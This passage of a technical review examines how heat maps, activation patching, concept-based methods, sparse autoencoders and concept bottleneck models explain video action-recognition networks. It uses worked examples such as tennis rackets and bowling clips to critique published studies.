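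Grad-CAM was not tested, and its smoother maps might be easier to read. But they are coarser, and they don't help with a cue that has no clear location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which affects the whole image. A video model could similarly rely on camera shake or compression, and a map would have to spread that evidence over the frame or place it somewhere misleading.

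In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed that the similarity index behind the numerical results barely distinguishes useless explanations from good ones. In a constructed example with a known shortcut, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. They proposed testing instead whether a second classifier can tell from a single explanation if the explained model learned the shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones, kept 30 of each for testing, and trained the classifier on explanations from the rest.

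On simple pictures of geometric shapes, the classifier's accuracy from heat maps was about 80% when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was between 84% and 90% even for pictures of the affected class that didn't contain the shortcut. So the maps contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measure suggested, though Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see it.

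This doesn't help someone who has a single model and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut. The second classifier was trained on 140 models with known shortcuts, and anyone able to build that collection already knows which shortcut to test for. The reply also doesn't affect the user study, since its results don't depend on the similarity index.

Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected shortcut on inputs that contain the cue, and computing the map for the class the cue is supposed to trigger. This also applies to video. To test whether a model relies on the tennis court, we would collect clips of people sweeping or walking across a court, rather than more tennis matches, and compute the map for "playing tennis". If the map highlights the court and replacing the court lowers the "playing tennis" score, that is evidence that the model uses the court as a shortcut.

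It is still an open question whether people could discover an unsuspected shortcut in a video model from its Grad-CAM maps. The models needed to test this already exist. Swin-T has the same accuracy on ordinary clips with and without StillMix, but one version recognises 18.2% of the SCUFO stills and the other 5.5%. Researchers could show volunteers maps from both versions, without saying what differs, and ask which model they would trust to recognise movement.

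## Why a location does not identify a concept

Suppose covering the racket in the tennis clip lowers the "playing tennis" score, while replacing the court barely changes it. A map that highlights the racket then marks the right location. But the racket's shape and its swing occupy the same patch of the same frames, and the model could be responding to either. We can't tell which from Grad-CAM or attention maps, however accurate, because both reduce everything the model computed at one place to a single number.

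### What the sum over channels removes

Consider one cell of a network's last grid, located on the racket, and two channels. One channel responds to the shape of a racket and the other to a swinging motion. With weights *a* and activations *A*, Grad-CAM gives the cell the value

*M* = max(0, *a*<sub>shape</sub> *A*<sub>shape</sub> + *a*<sub>swing</sub> *A*<sub>swing</sub>).

| Weights (shape, swing) | Activations (shape, swing) | Heat |
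|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| 1, −1 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A player holding a racket without moving it might produce activations of 5 and 0, and a player practising the stroke with a rolled-up towel might produce 0 and 5. The cell is equally bright in both cases, although the model has detected different things.

With weights of 1 and −1, two strong signals leave the cell as dark as one where neither channel responded. This could happen for the class "repairing a racket", where the shape counts in favour and a swing counts against. Yet removing the swing signal would raise the class score, and removing the shape signal would lower it.

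Real networks have many more channels. Each cell of C3D's last grid has 512 activations, which Grad-CAM reduces to one weighted sum. The activations can therefore change in 511 independent ways without changing the sum or the map. HiResCAM divides the class score exactly among the cells, but it also adds up the channels, so it has the same limit.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined a network that estimates people's ages from portrait photographs. Its heat maps mark the eyes of a small child, a young adult and a person over 60. Their own analysis, described below, suggests that the network responded to large irises in the child, the visible white of the eye in the young adult and wrinkles in the older person. They also found that heat maps for a bird classifier nearly always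 mark the head or upper body, whatever the species.

An obvious remedy is to split the sum into parts and show several maps. *DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this for image models. It keeps the channels with the largest gradients, weights them as Grad-CAM does, and uses singular value decomposition to find a few patterns that many channels share. For a picture of a dog wearing a shirt, one map covers the dog and another the shirt.

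But the decomposition relies on concepts occupying different areas, as the dog and the shirt do. If the shape channel and the swing channel respond in the same cells and in the same proportions, it returns a single map for both. It can also mix concepts that partly overlap, because its maps must be orthogonal, meaning their cell-by-cell products add up to zero. Suppose that in a row of three cells the racket's map is (1, 1, 0) and the arm's map is (0, 1, 1). Apart from scale, the decomposition gives (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), neither of which is a map of the racket or the arm.

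Viewing each channel separately would avoid the decomposition but require us to know what each channel detects. The example above assumed the labels "shape" and "swing". Yang and colleagues say that individual channels are hard to interpret as concepts, so they look for shared patterns. *Multi-Moments in Time* (2019) uses class activation maps to locate the evidence for a video model's predictions, and a separate procedure, network dissection, to identify the concepts the model has learned. Network dissection compares a model's responses with labelled examples. Its labels originally covered objects, scenes, object parts, textures and materials, so it could have found a racket channel but not a swing channel. *Multi-Moments in Time* added labels for actions.

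### The same loss in an attention map

An attention weight shows how heavily one token weights another token's value vector, but not what that vector encodes or how later layers use it. Suppose the class token gives the racket token a weight of 0.6, and the racket token's value vector has one coordinate for shape and one for swing. A value vector of (5, 0) adds (3, 0) to the class token, while (0, 5) adds (0, 3). The attention map shows 0.6 in both cases, even though the later layers receive different information.

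The class-specific maps of Chefer and colleagues, which multiply attention weights by gradients, bring the value vector in but reduce it to a sum. If *g<sub>d</sub>* is the gradient of the class score with respect to coordinate *d* of what a head gives the class token, the gradient with respect to its weight on token *j* is

∂*s<sub>c</sub>*/∂*α<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>d</sub> *g<sub>d</sub>* *v<sub>jd</sub>*.

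This is the same kind of sum as Grad-CAM's channel sum, but it uses value coordinates instead of activations. If both coordinates have a gradient of 1, the value vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) both give 5. If the gradients are 1 and −1, the value vector (5, 5) gives 0. Rollout doesn't use the value vectors, so it can't distinguish these cases either.

### A strike and a gutter ball

In March 2026, Chereddy published a study of what a video transformer represents at the places its maps mark. The model is ViViT-B/16x2, trained on Kinetics-400. The study uses two ten-second clips, one of a bowling ball hitting the pins for a strike and one of a ball rolling into the gutter. The model correctly labels both "bowling", and Kinetics has no separate classes for good and bad throws. Chereddy wanted to know whether the model still represents the outcome of the throw.

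The heat maps highlighted the relevant places. One map showed how much each token contributed to the "bowling" score. In the strike clip, the highest contributions came mostly from the rolling ball and its impact on the pins. Chereddy also mapped the class token's attention in one head of layer 10. In the strike clip, this attention followed the ball and then moved to the pins on impact. In the gutter clip, it was first on the gutter and later on the pins, which were still standing.

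The maps don't support Chereddy's name for this head, "outcome detector". The ball goes to different places in the two clips, so a head that attends to balls and pins but carries no information about success would produce the same maps. Chereddy concedes that the maps identified the important region but gave little insight into how the model represented what happened there.

Chereddy next tried linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states. Chereddy trained one on the class token at each layer to tell the strike clip from the gutter clip, and they were 100% accurate from layer 0 onwards. Chereddy rightly regards this as a failure. With only one clip of each kind, a probe can succeed by using any difference between the recordings, such as the lighting or the colour of the lane. Perfect accuracy in the first layer, before the model has done much processing,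 suggests that the probes used differences of this sort.

Chereddy then subtracted the model's activations for the gutter clip from those for the strike clip in each layer. The size of the difference grew from about 75 in layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer. The paper calls this an increase of more than 300%, but it is about 230%. Chereddy infers that the later layers compute the outcome, since a difference in background texture would already be present in the early layers. But later layers can also amplify a difference in background. The study doesn't report how much the activations differ between two strikes by different bowlers, or how much the activations themselves grow over the same layers.

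Chereddy also tested whether the model needed the regions that the map ranked highest, by setting the top 10% of tokens (313) to zero. The "bowling" score fell from 17.00 to 16.66 in the strike clip and from 16.52 to 16.50 in the gutter clip. The runner-up in both clips, "throwing ball", remained more than seven points behind.

Chereddy takes the result of setting the 313 highest-ranked tokens to zero as strong causal evidence that the model computes the outcome separately from the label. The experiment doesn't show that, because it measured only the "bowling" score and not how the difference between strike and gutter changed. A simpler explanation is that the other 90% of the tokens, which may include the lane and the bowler, are enough to recognise bowling. The paper also doesn't specify the layer in which the tokens were set to zero. If it was a late layer, the class token may already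 have incorporated their information. The experiment also had no comparison with 313 randomly chosen tokens, so we can't tell whether the highest-ranked tokens mattered more than others.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching is the study's main experiment. It means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another and observing what changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic version as three passes through the model, which for the bowling clips work as follows:

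1. The model processes the strike clip, and the researcher saves the output of one component, such as the MLP in layer 6.
2. The model processes the gutter clip without any changes.
3. The model processes the gutter clip again, but the researcher replaces the output of that component with the saved one and lets the later layers continue from there.

If the third run is closer to the strike run than the second was, the copied activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the clips. A heat map can't provide this evidence because producing one doesn't change what the model computes.

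Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why copying activations from another input is usually more informative than setting them to zero. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a language model has to represent the sentence's language, the landmark and that the question concerns a place. Setting an activation to zero can disrupt any of these. Copying from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying from an Italian version changes only the language. The choice of the two inputs therefore determines what the experiment can show.

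The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose one component in the bowling model detects that the ball reaches the pins, another detects falling pins, and a third signals a strike only if both respond. Copying either detector's output from the strike run into the gutter run has no effect, because the other detector still does not respond. Copying either one from the gutter run into the strike run removes the signal. If either detector were enough by itself, copying its output from the strike run would produce the signal, and copying its output from the gutter run would have no effect. This example, adapted from one by Heimersheim and Nanda, shows that an unchanged output does not always mean the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, contrary to what *PatchLens* says.

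Chereddy copied one component at a time, and only from the strike run into the gutter run. The table shows how much of the last-layer difference between the clips each copy recovered.

| Layer | Attention block | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

Attention blocks recovered between 37% and 54% of the difference, and MLP blocks between 42% and 60%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence from different parts of the clip and that the MLPs combine it into a concept of success. No single component recovered all of the difference, and Chereddy takes this as a sign that the model builds the concept over many layers.

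### How much the patching results support

The fourteen percentages add up to more than 670%, so they are not shares of a whole. A copied activation contains the results of everything the model computed before it. The output of the layer 9 MLP in the strike run, for example, depends on attention in layers 0 to 9. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this in general. A later component can restore a model's behaviour by passing on what earlier ones computed, so a high percentage for an MLP doesn't show that the MLP formed the concept.

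Attention and MLPs are also close. MLPs lead by only 2 percentage points in layer 7, and attention leads by 4 points in layer 10. Averaged over the seven layers, MLPs recover 50% and attention blocks recover 45%. The study has only one pair of clips, and a different pair could easily reverse a gap this small.

The measure of recovery has a more serious problem. Let *d* be the original difference between the strike and gutter activations in the last layer, and *p* the change that a copied component produces there. The formula is

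recovery = 100 × sign(*p* · *d*) × ‖*p*‖ / ‖*d*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and *p* · *d* is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. It compares the lengths of the vectors but uses only the sign of their agreement in direction.

Suppose *d* is (10, 0). A copy that changes the state by (5, 0) moves it halfway towards the strike run and scores 50%. A copy that changes it by (1, 5) moves it only a tenth of the way, and mostly in an unrelated direction, yet scores 51%. A measure that counts only movement along *d* would give 50% and 10%. All fourteen recoveries are positive, which would be surprising if the copies pushed the state in random directions, so they probably move it somewhat towards the strike run, but the published figures don't show how far.

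Copying an activation from an unrelated clip, such as one of somebody playing the violin, might also produce a large change, and the study did not include this control.

Patching traces whatever differs between two inputs, so even a perfect measure would not show what that difference is. The Colosseum and Louvre sentences differ by one word, but two bowling clips can differ in bowler, lane, lighting, camera angle and the path of the ball. Chereddy acknowledges that the result may depend on features of this pair, such as background textures, and may not hold for other clips or models.

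The experiments also do not show that the model uses the outcome for anything. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure a difference between two output scores, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome". ViViT has no output scores for "strike" and "gutter ball", so Chereddy had to measure a difference between internal states. Heimersheim and Nanda accept internal measures in some cases, but the internal quantity has to represent the property in question, which is what Chereddy's study set out to establish.

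Three results hold despite these objections. The model's internal states differ between two clips with the same label, and this difference grows in later layers. Copying a single attention or MLP block from one run to the other changes the last layer substantially. The model also still recognises bowling after losing the tokens ranked highest in its contribution map. The evidence doesn't establish that the difference represents success, that MLPs are its main source, or that the model has the "hidden knowledge" Chereddy attributes to it. The study still usefully illustrates why a location does not identify a concept, because its maps marked the ball and the pins but left open what the model represented there.

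A stronger version would use many strikes and gutter balls filmed on the same lanes. Researchers could train a probe on some lanes and test it on others, so it couldn't rely on the background. They could also copy activations in both directions and include pairs of strikes as a control. Chereddy plans to automate the search for the components involved and apply it to a large sample of clips. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) has done something similar for image transformers by finding the connections between components that matter for recognising a class. Finding the connections would narrow down where in the model to look, but researchers would still have to work out what information passes through them.

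### Heat maps for one concept at a time

We can compute a heat map for a single concept instead of a whole class. For example, we could make one map for the racket and another for the swing, and compare them. Several methods for images make such maps, and they overcome part of the problem.

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, passes relevance backwards from the class score, as the first method of Chefer and colleagues does. If unit *j* has relevance *R<sub>j</sub>*, *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of input *i* to it and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the sum of all contributions, input *i* receives

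*R<sub>i←j</sub>* = (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / *z<sub>j</sub>*) *R<sub>j</sub>*.

An ordinary relevance map adds up the relevance that reaches each pixel through all channels. Concept relevance propagation blocks all channels in a chosen layer except one, so the map shows only what passed through that channel. If a pixel on the racket receives 3 units through the shape channel and 2 through the swing channel, the ordinary map shows 5 and the separate maps show 3 and 2. The method can therefore distinguish the two tennis players whose Grad-CAM maps looked the same, provided we know which concept each channel represents.

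A heat map doesn't show which concept a channel represents, as Achtibat and colleagues say. To interpret a channel, they collect the images in which it was most relevant to the prediction and crop them to the relevant parts. A person then decides what the cropped images have in common and names the channel, for example "fur" or "eye".

Knowing where a model responds does not always identify the concept it responds to. In one image classifier, a channel responded to the thin white letters of watermarks, which helped the network recognise photographs of safes. The same channel helped it recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. A map for this channel would show where thin pale lines mattered, but whether we called them letters, whiskers or threads would depend on the examples we looked at.

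Knowing the concept helps people. Achtibat and colleagues trained one image classifier to use a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. They showed participants explanations and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. With concept maps and example images, participants answered correctly in 89% of cases where the border had an effect and 73% where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, and guessing would give 50%. However, participants were told which flaw to look for, and they saw the concept maps and example images together, so the benefit of each is unknown. They also rated this combination the least clear of the five kinds of explanation tested.

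Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, choose the concepts before making the maps. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model then finds these attributes in the images, and ConEx keeps the ones that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. For each concept, it averages the classifier's activations over 100 segments that show the concept, does the same for 100 segments that show other concepts, and subtracts one average from the other. The result gives every channel a weight *u<sub>k</sub>*, and the concept's location map is

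*M*<sub>concept</sub>(*i,j*) = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *u<sub>k</sub>* *A<sub>k</sub>(i,j)*).

This is Grad-CAM's formula with weights for a concept instead of a class, so different activations can produce the same heat. The examples used to compute the weights can also mix concepts. Suppose we apply the method to tennis clips in which nearly every racket is moving. If activations average 5 for shape and 4 for swing in the racket segments, and 0 for both in the others, the weights are 5 and 4. On the map labelled "racket", a still racket with activations (5, 0) would then score 25, and a swinging arm without a racket, with activations (0, 5), would score 20.

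ConEx combines the location map with relevance for the class, then sets the region the map marks to zero and treats the drop in class probability as the concept's influence. Because this removes everything in the region, the drop in a tennis clip would include the effect of the swing as well as the racket's shape. It would therefore measure the importance of the region but be reported as the importance of a concept.

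Standard tests don't detect this problem. On ImageNet with a ResNet50 network, ConEx scores better than Grad-CAM on both insertion (59.1 versus 54.8) and deletion (8.5 versus 12.7, where lower is better). But these scores depend only on how a method ranks the pixels, so swapping the labels "yellow beak" and "black eye" wouldn't change them. Elisha and colleagues therefore also test whether each concept's weights match new segments of the same concept, and ConEx does better on this than three earlier concept methods. If the new segments also show moving rackets, however, this test can't distinguish the racket's shape from its swing either.

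*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) builds the concept maps into the classifier. Its method, SALF-CBM, also takes its list of concepts from a language model. To locate them in the training images, it draws a red circle around one place after another and uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits the circled area. It then trains a new layer on top of an existing network to reproduce these scores, with one map per concept. A final layer averages each map and uses the averages to predict the class.

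The new classifier bases its predictions on the maps, which is a clear advantage over ConEx. But, as with DANCE, the explanation applies only to the retrained model, so a "racket" map doesn't show that the original model relied on rackets. The maps also reproduce CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP associates a tennis court with the word "racket", the new layer learns to mark the court as a racket.

| Method | Where the concept comes from | How the map locates it | Which model it explains |
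|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | A channel, which a person names from example images | Passes relevance back through that channel only | The original |
| ConEx | A language model's list and a segmentation model's masks | Adds up channels with weights learned from examples of the concept | The original |
| SALF-CBM | A language model's list and CLIP's scores | Trains a layer with one map per concept | A new classifier built on the original network |

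In all three methods, another source identifies the concept, and the heat map then locates it. This makes the maps more informative, but their labels are only as reliable as that source.

These methods raise further difficulties when applied to video. *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (2022) passes relevance backwards through 3D networks to measure how frames depend on one another, not to separate concepts. Single units in transformers are often hard to interpret. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) first uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's internal state into components that are easier to name, then measures how much each component contributes to CLIP's output. ConEx can learn concept weights for image transformers, but its full location maps work only for convolutional networks.

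A movement is also harder to specify than an object. A segmentation model can outline a racket in a still image, and CLIP can judge whether a circled area contains one, but neither can find a swing in a single frame. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe that people understand movements intuitively but find them difficult to put into words, which is why their method, DANCE, represents motion by poses.

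We can also supply example clips, as Saha and colleagues do for a video version of TCAV. They repeat a still image of an object to represent a purely spatial concept and use clips of moving objects or people for concepts that include motion. But a clip of a swinging racket still shows the racket, so to isolate the swing we would also need clips of people making the same movement with other objects or empty hands.

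## Methods that identify the concepts in a video model

To find out whether a model responds to a racket's shape or to its swing, researchers can collect examples of each and compare how the model processes them. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, turns this comparison into a score. TCAV avoids Grad-CAM's step of adding all the channels together at each position, but it doesn't show where in the clip the concept appears.

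### Turning examples into a direction

To test the concept "moving racket", we collect clips that show one and clips that don't, and run both groups through the trained model. At a chosen layer, each clip produces a list of activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per activation. A linear classifier finds a plane that separates the two groups of points. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to this plane and points towards the clips that show the concept.

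The next step uses ordinary clips from the class we want to explain, such as "playing tennis". If *h(x)* is the list of activations for clip *x*, the model's sensitivity to the concept is

*D(x)* = ∇*s<sub>c</sub>*(*h(x)*) · *v*,

which measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move a little way along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of clips for which *D(x)* is positive.

Suppose the layer has two channels and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). A clip with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and one with gradient (0.5, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Only the first clip counts toward the TCAV score, because its sensitivity is positive. If 24 of 30 tennis clips have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

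The score counts a sensitivity of 0.001 as much as one of 1.0, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the concept accounts for 80% of the prediction. The score is even less informative when only a linear layer lies between the chosen layer and the class scores, because the gradient is then the same for every clip and each direction scores exactly 0 or 1.

A linear classifier returns a plane for any two groups of clips, even two picked at random. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure with several random sets and check whether the concept's scores differ reliably from those of random directions.

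A linear probe, like those in the bowling study, can show that a layer contains information about rackets, but the model may never use that information. TCAV also uses the gradient to show whether a small change in the racket direction would affect the class score. However, like ConEx's weights, this direction captures every consistent difference between the two groups of clips, including a court that appears in all the racket clips.

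### Still and moving rackets

Saha and colleagues adapted the method to video and tested it on Video Swin with 30 clips of one class, "playing tennis". They used an object detector to cut people, rackets and balls out of Kinetics tennis videos, checked the results by hand and made 25 to 30 clips for each concept. Clips for static concepts repeated a still cut-out, while clips for moving concepts followed an object from frame to frame. Random clips, including some of dining and dancing, served as a control.

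The static concepts were hard to tell apart from the random set in the early layers, and the random set still had some importance in the last layer tested. The moving concepts stood out much more in the later layers, where the random set had almost no importance. When Saha and colleagues compared still and moving versions of the same concept, the moving version was more important in most layers and had all the importance in the last. They repeated the test with ten other random sets and found that the scores for the moving concepts were statistically significant.

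These results fit a model that relies on movement, but the clips differ in other ways too. A repeated picture contains no movement, which is rare in Kinetics, so the direction from "still racket" to "moving racket" may capture movement of any kind. The frames in each moving clip also had to be the same size, so Saha and colleagues padded the smaller cut-outs, and the width of the padding could change from frame to frame. Because the cut-out follows the racket, it removes much of the racket's path across the picture.

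The last layer's complete preference for movement may exaggerate the difference. If the comparison includes only two concepts, their directions are opposite, so a clip's score can't rise along both. A slight preference shared by all 30 clips would then give the same result as a strong one.

The choice of concepts also limits the findings. A moving clip of a person playing tennis is nearly an example of the class, so we learn little from its importance about which part of the action matters. Saha and colleagues call their results preliminary and want tests on other models.

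TCAV can also test only the concepts that somebody supplies, so it won't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### Grouping pieces of video

An alternative is to cut videos into pieces, group the pieces that produce similar activations and ask afterwards what each group has in common. Ji, Wang and Kato (2023) did this for ten Kinetics classes and three 3D networks in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*. They used 200 training videos per class and divided each video into supervoxels, which are patches of similar pixels that extend over several frames. They did this three times per video, producing 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that both a wristwatch and a whole arm could be a piece. After removing near-duplicates, they placed each piece on a grey background, ran it through the network and sorted the pieces by their activations into 25 groups per class. The 40 pieces nearest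 the centre of a group represent one concept.

Ji and colleagues then computed a TCAV score for each group, using whole videos from another dataset as examples that lack the concept. For "bending back", the two highest-scoring groups, at 0.94 and 0.89, show body parts and the bending movement. The two lowest, at 0.26 and 0.25, show mostly background. The method doesn't name the groups, so a person has to look at the pieces and decide what they show.

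To test the scores, the researchers started with a blank clip and added one concept's pieces at a time. The table shows accuracy on 480 test videos after they had added five concepts. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Network | Whole clip | Five highest-scoring concepts | Five random concepts | Five lowest-scoring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 79.6% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| R3D | 75.6% | 46.7% | 41.3% | 41.5% |
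| I3D | 85.6% | 61.9% | 56.7% | 55.8% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that their method reveals which concepts the networks focus on, but on C3D the highest-scoring concepts beat random ones by only 2.7 percentage points, or 13 videos. With a single concept added, I3D was slightly more accurate with a random concept (25.8%) than with the highest-scoring one (23.3%). Most of the recovered accuracy therefore seems to come from showing the network more of the clip, whichever concepts it contains. The ranking was more useful on KTH, the small dataset with plain backgrounds, where C3D reached 46.2% accuracy with the top five concepts and 32.9% with five random ones.

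How the researchers computed the directions may have weakened the ranking. Every example of a concept was a cut-out on grey, while the examples without it were complete videos. A classifier can separate these groups by the grey area alone, so the directions for "hand" and "grass" may both contain a large component for "mostly grey clip". The scores for R3D and I3D are also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues used the pooled features just before the final linear layer, where the gradient of the class score is the same for every video. Each direction should therefore score exactly 0 or 1 under their formula, and any value in between would have to come from something else, such as averaging over several sets of random videos.

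*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduced VTCD, which brings this approach to transformers. VTCD groups tubelets, small regions of a video followed over time, into recurring concepts and estimates how important each concept is to the model's output. Kowal and colleagues applied it to models trained for different purposes and found similar concepts in several of them. In early layers, these concepts formed a general set of patterns over space and time, while in later layers some followed an object through the clip. The researchers compared the concepts with labels that people could understand, but descriptions such as "object tracking" are still their interpretation of what the tubelets have in common.

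A tubelet over a swinging racket, like a bright patch in a heat map, doesn't show whether the model is responding to the racket's shape or its movement. The other tubelets in its group can help distinguish the two. If the group includes rackets lying on a bench, the tubelets probably share the shape, and if it includes swinging arms without rackets, they more likely share the movement. Comparing tubelets in the group can't separate shape from movement when every racket in the videos is swinging.

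### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder breaks up a model's internal vectors rather than its videos. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such autoencoders on 10,000 clips processed by DINOv2, an image model that handles each frame separately, or by VideoMAE, a video model. Both models represent each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns this vector into 6,144 features, sets all but the 64 largest to zero, and approximates the original vector from those 64. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one thing people can recognise, because so few are active at once.

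On Something-Something V2, one feature responded to flat surfaces in clips of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. Another responded to the hand in clips of someone pushing an object off a table. As with the groups of video pieces, people have to infer these descriptions from the clips that activate a feature most. Few features corresponded closely to an action. Among the eight clips that activated a feature most, the most common action class appeared 1.36 times on average, where the minimum is 1.

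The features also tended to flicker. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, absent in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. This happens because the autoencoder keeps only the top 64 features, so a feature that slips from 64th to 65th place disappears even if its value has barely changed. Dokme and Vishwanath found that the correlation between values in successive frames was 0.435 for DINOv2's own vectors and 0.277 for the autoencoder's features.

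They reduced the flickering by training the autoencoder to use similar features at the same position in successive frames. One version, which also divided the features into two groups, raised the correlation to 0.462. But its features explained 28% of the variance in the original vectors, compared with 45% for the standard autoencoder. This training also relies on the assumption that an object stays in roughly the same place from one frame to the next, which is less reliable when the camera moves.

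DINOv2 and VideoMAE don't output action labels, so Dokme and Vishwanath trained a linear classifier on the features and measured importance by removing those with the largest weights. For DINOv2, with the reward for consistency over time, removing the top ten features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random ones made no real difference. Removing the top 100 lowered accuracy only to 16.1%, so the drop after removing ten doesn't simply measure how much information those features carry. The classifier had learned to balance many features against one another, and removing a few of the strongest may have upset that balance.

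Accuracy is also poor evidence that the features are meaningful. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the autoencoder fixed, random directions for rebuilding the vectors and trained only the part that computes the features. The classifier reached 19.6% accuracy with these features and 19.7% with fully learned ones. The autoencoder rebuilt the vectors much better with learned directions, so those directions captured structure in the activations, but that structure need not match human concepts.

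Researchers often test whether a feature responds to one thing by measuring how similar its most activating clips are. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 when similarity was computed from each model's own vectors. When Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP to measure similarity for both models, all the scores were between 0.67 and 0.68. They take this to mean that both models' features are equally clear. It could also mean that CLIP gives most pairs of these clips about the same similarity score. Scoring randomly chosen clips would help to check this.

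In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that some features of their autoencoders for CLIP responded to several unrelated things, even with 64 or 128 features active at once. Their software also supports ViViT, so researchers could train an autoencoder on a model that classifies actions, remove features inside that model and record the model's own class scores. Those scores would be better evidence than the accuracy of a classifier added afterwards.

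### DANCE: predicting through poses, objects and scenes

The methods described so far look for concepts in a model whose training did not constrain how it encodes evidence. A concept bottleneck model instead computes a score for each concept and chooses the class from those scores alone. In DANCE, a concept bottleneck model by Lee and colleagues, the concepts are movements, objects and scenes.

To find the movements, DANCE selects moments in the training videos where the picture changes distinctly and takes a short clip around each. A pose estimator marks the positions of the person's joints in every frame. DANCE then discards unreliable pose sequences and groups the rest by similarity. Each group becomes an unnamed movement concept, which DANCE displays as a typical sequence of stick figures without clothing or background.

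For the other two types, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, which objects and places commonly go with each action. A model that matches video with text then scored how well each word or phrase fits each training video. They trained a linear layer to predict all three types of concept from the output of an existing video encoder, which they left unchanged. A final linear layer, trained to favor using few concepts, turns the concept scores into class scores.

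DANCE's last step is linear, so a concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight. If a "lowering" movement scores 0.8 with a weight of 2 for "bench press", and "bench" scores 0.5 with a weight of 1, they contribute 1.6 and 0.5. The class score is the sum of all the concepts' contributions and a constant, so DANCE's explanation of this last step is exact. Users can also set a concept to zero to see how the prediction changes. DANCE had labelled one clip of a cricket shot as table tennis, and removing the scene concept "table tennis club" led to the correct label.

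The earlier step, which predicts the concepts, is less transparent. DANCE uses the pose estimator only to label the training videos. When it classifies a new clip, it predicts the movement concepts from the encoder's summary of the whole clip, without measuring anyone's pose. If people in the training videos lower their arms in this way only on a bench, the layer can learn to predict "lowering" from the bench. The explanation would then cite the movement even though the model had relied on the bench.

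Lee and colleagues report two results that count against this in particular cases. When they reversed a clip of a person bowing, DANCE changed its prediction to "burpee" and displayed concepts that resemble standing up. The scene was the same in both directions, so it can't explain the change. They also tested DANCE on UCF-101 clips with new backgrounds, from the SCUBA benchmark. In clips of volleyball spiking, a relevant movement concept was still active, but the final layer gave it a weight of zero. Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and introduced one. Similar changes for three classes together raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.0%. The gain shows that people can repair a fault once they have found it, but the researchers apparently found these faults in the same altered clips they used to measure the improvement.

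In its developers' tests, DANCE was about as accurate as a plain classifier on the same encoder. It scored 87.5% on UCF-101, compared with 88.4% for the plain classifier. The gap was larger on HAA-100, a set of 100 finely distinguished human actions (70.7% against 73.5%). DANCE was slightly ahead on KTH (91.1% against 89.7%) and on Penn Action, another set of human actions (98.1% against 97.8%).

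### What the user studies compared

Lee and colleagues also asked people to compare DANCE's explanations with those of VTCD and two bottleneck models, one with concepts written by GPT-4o and one with the attributes that come with UCF-101. Participants saw a video with two explanations and said which better helped them understand why the model predicted the action. In each comparison, more than 70% of the answers favoured DANCE.

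The study did not compare DANCE with Grad-CAM, which appears in the paper only in a bench press example, where its map doesn't show whether the barbell or its movement mattered. The study supports a preference for DANCE over VTCD's highlighted regions, but it doesn't show that people find DANCE clearer than Grad-CAM. Preference also measures how helpful an explanation seems, which can differ from how accurately it describes the model. For example, a layer could predict "lowering" from the bench instead of the movement and still display a convincing stick figure.

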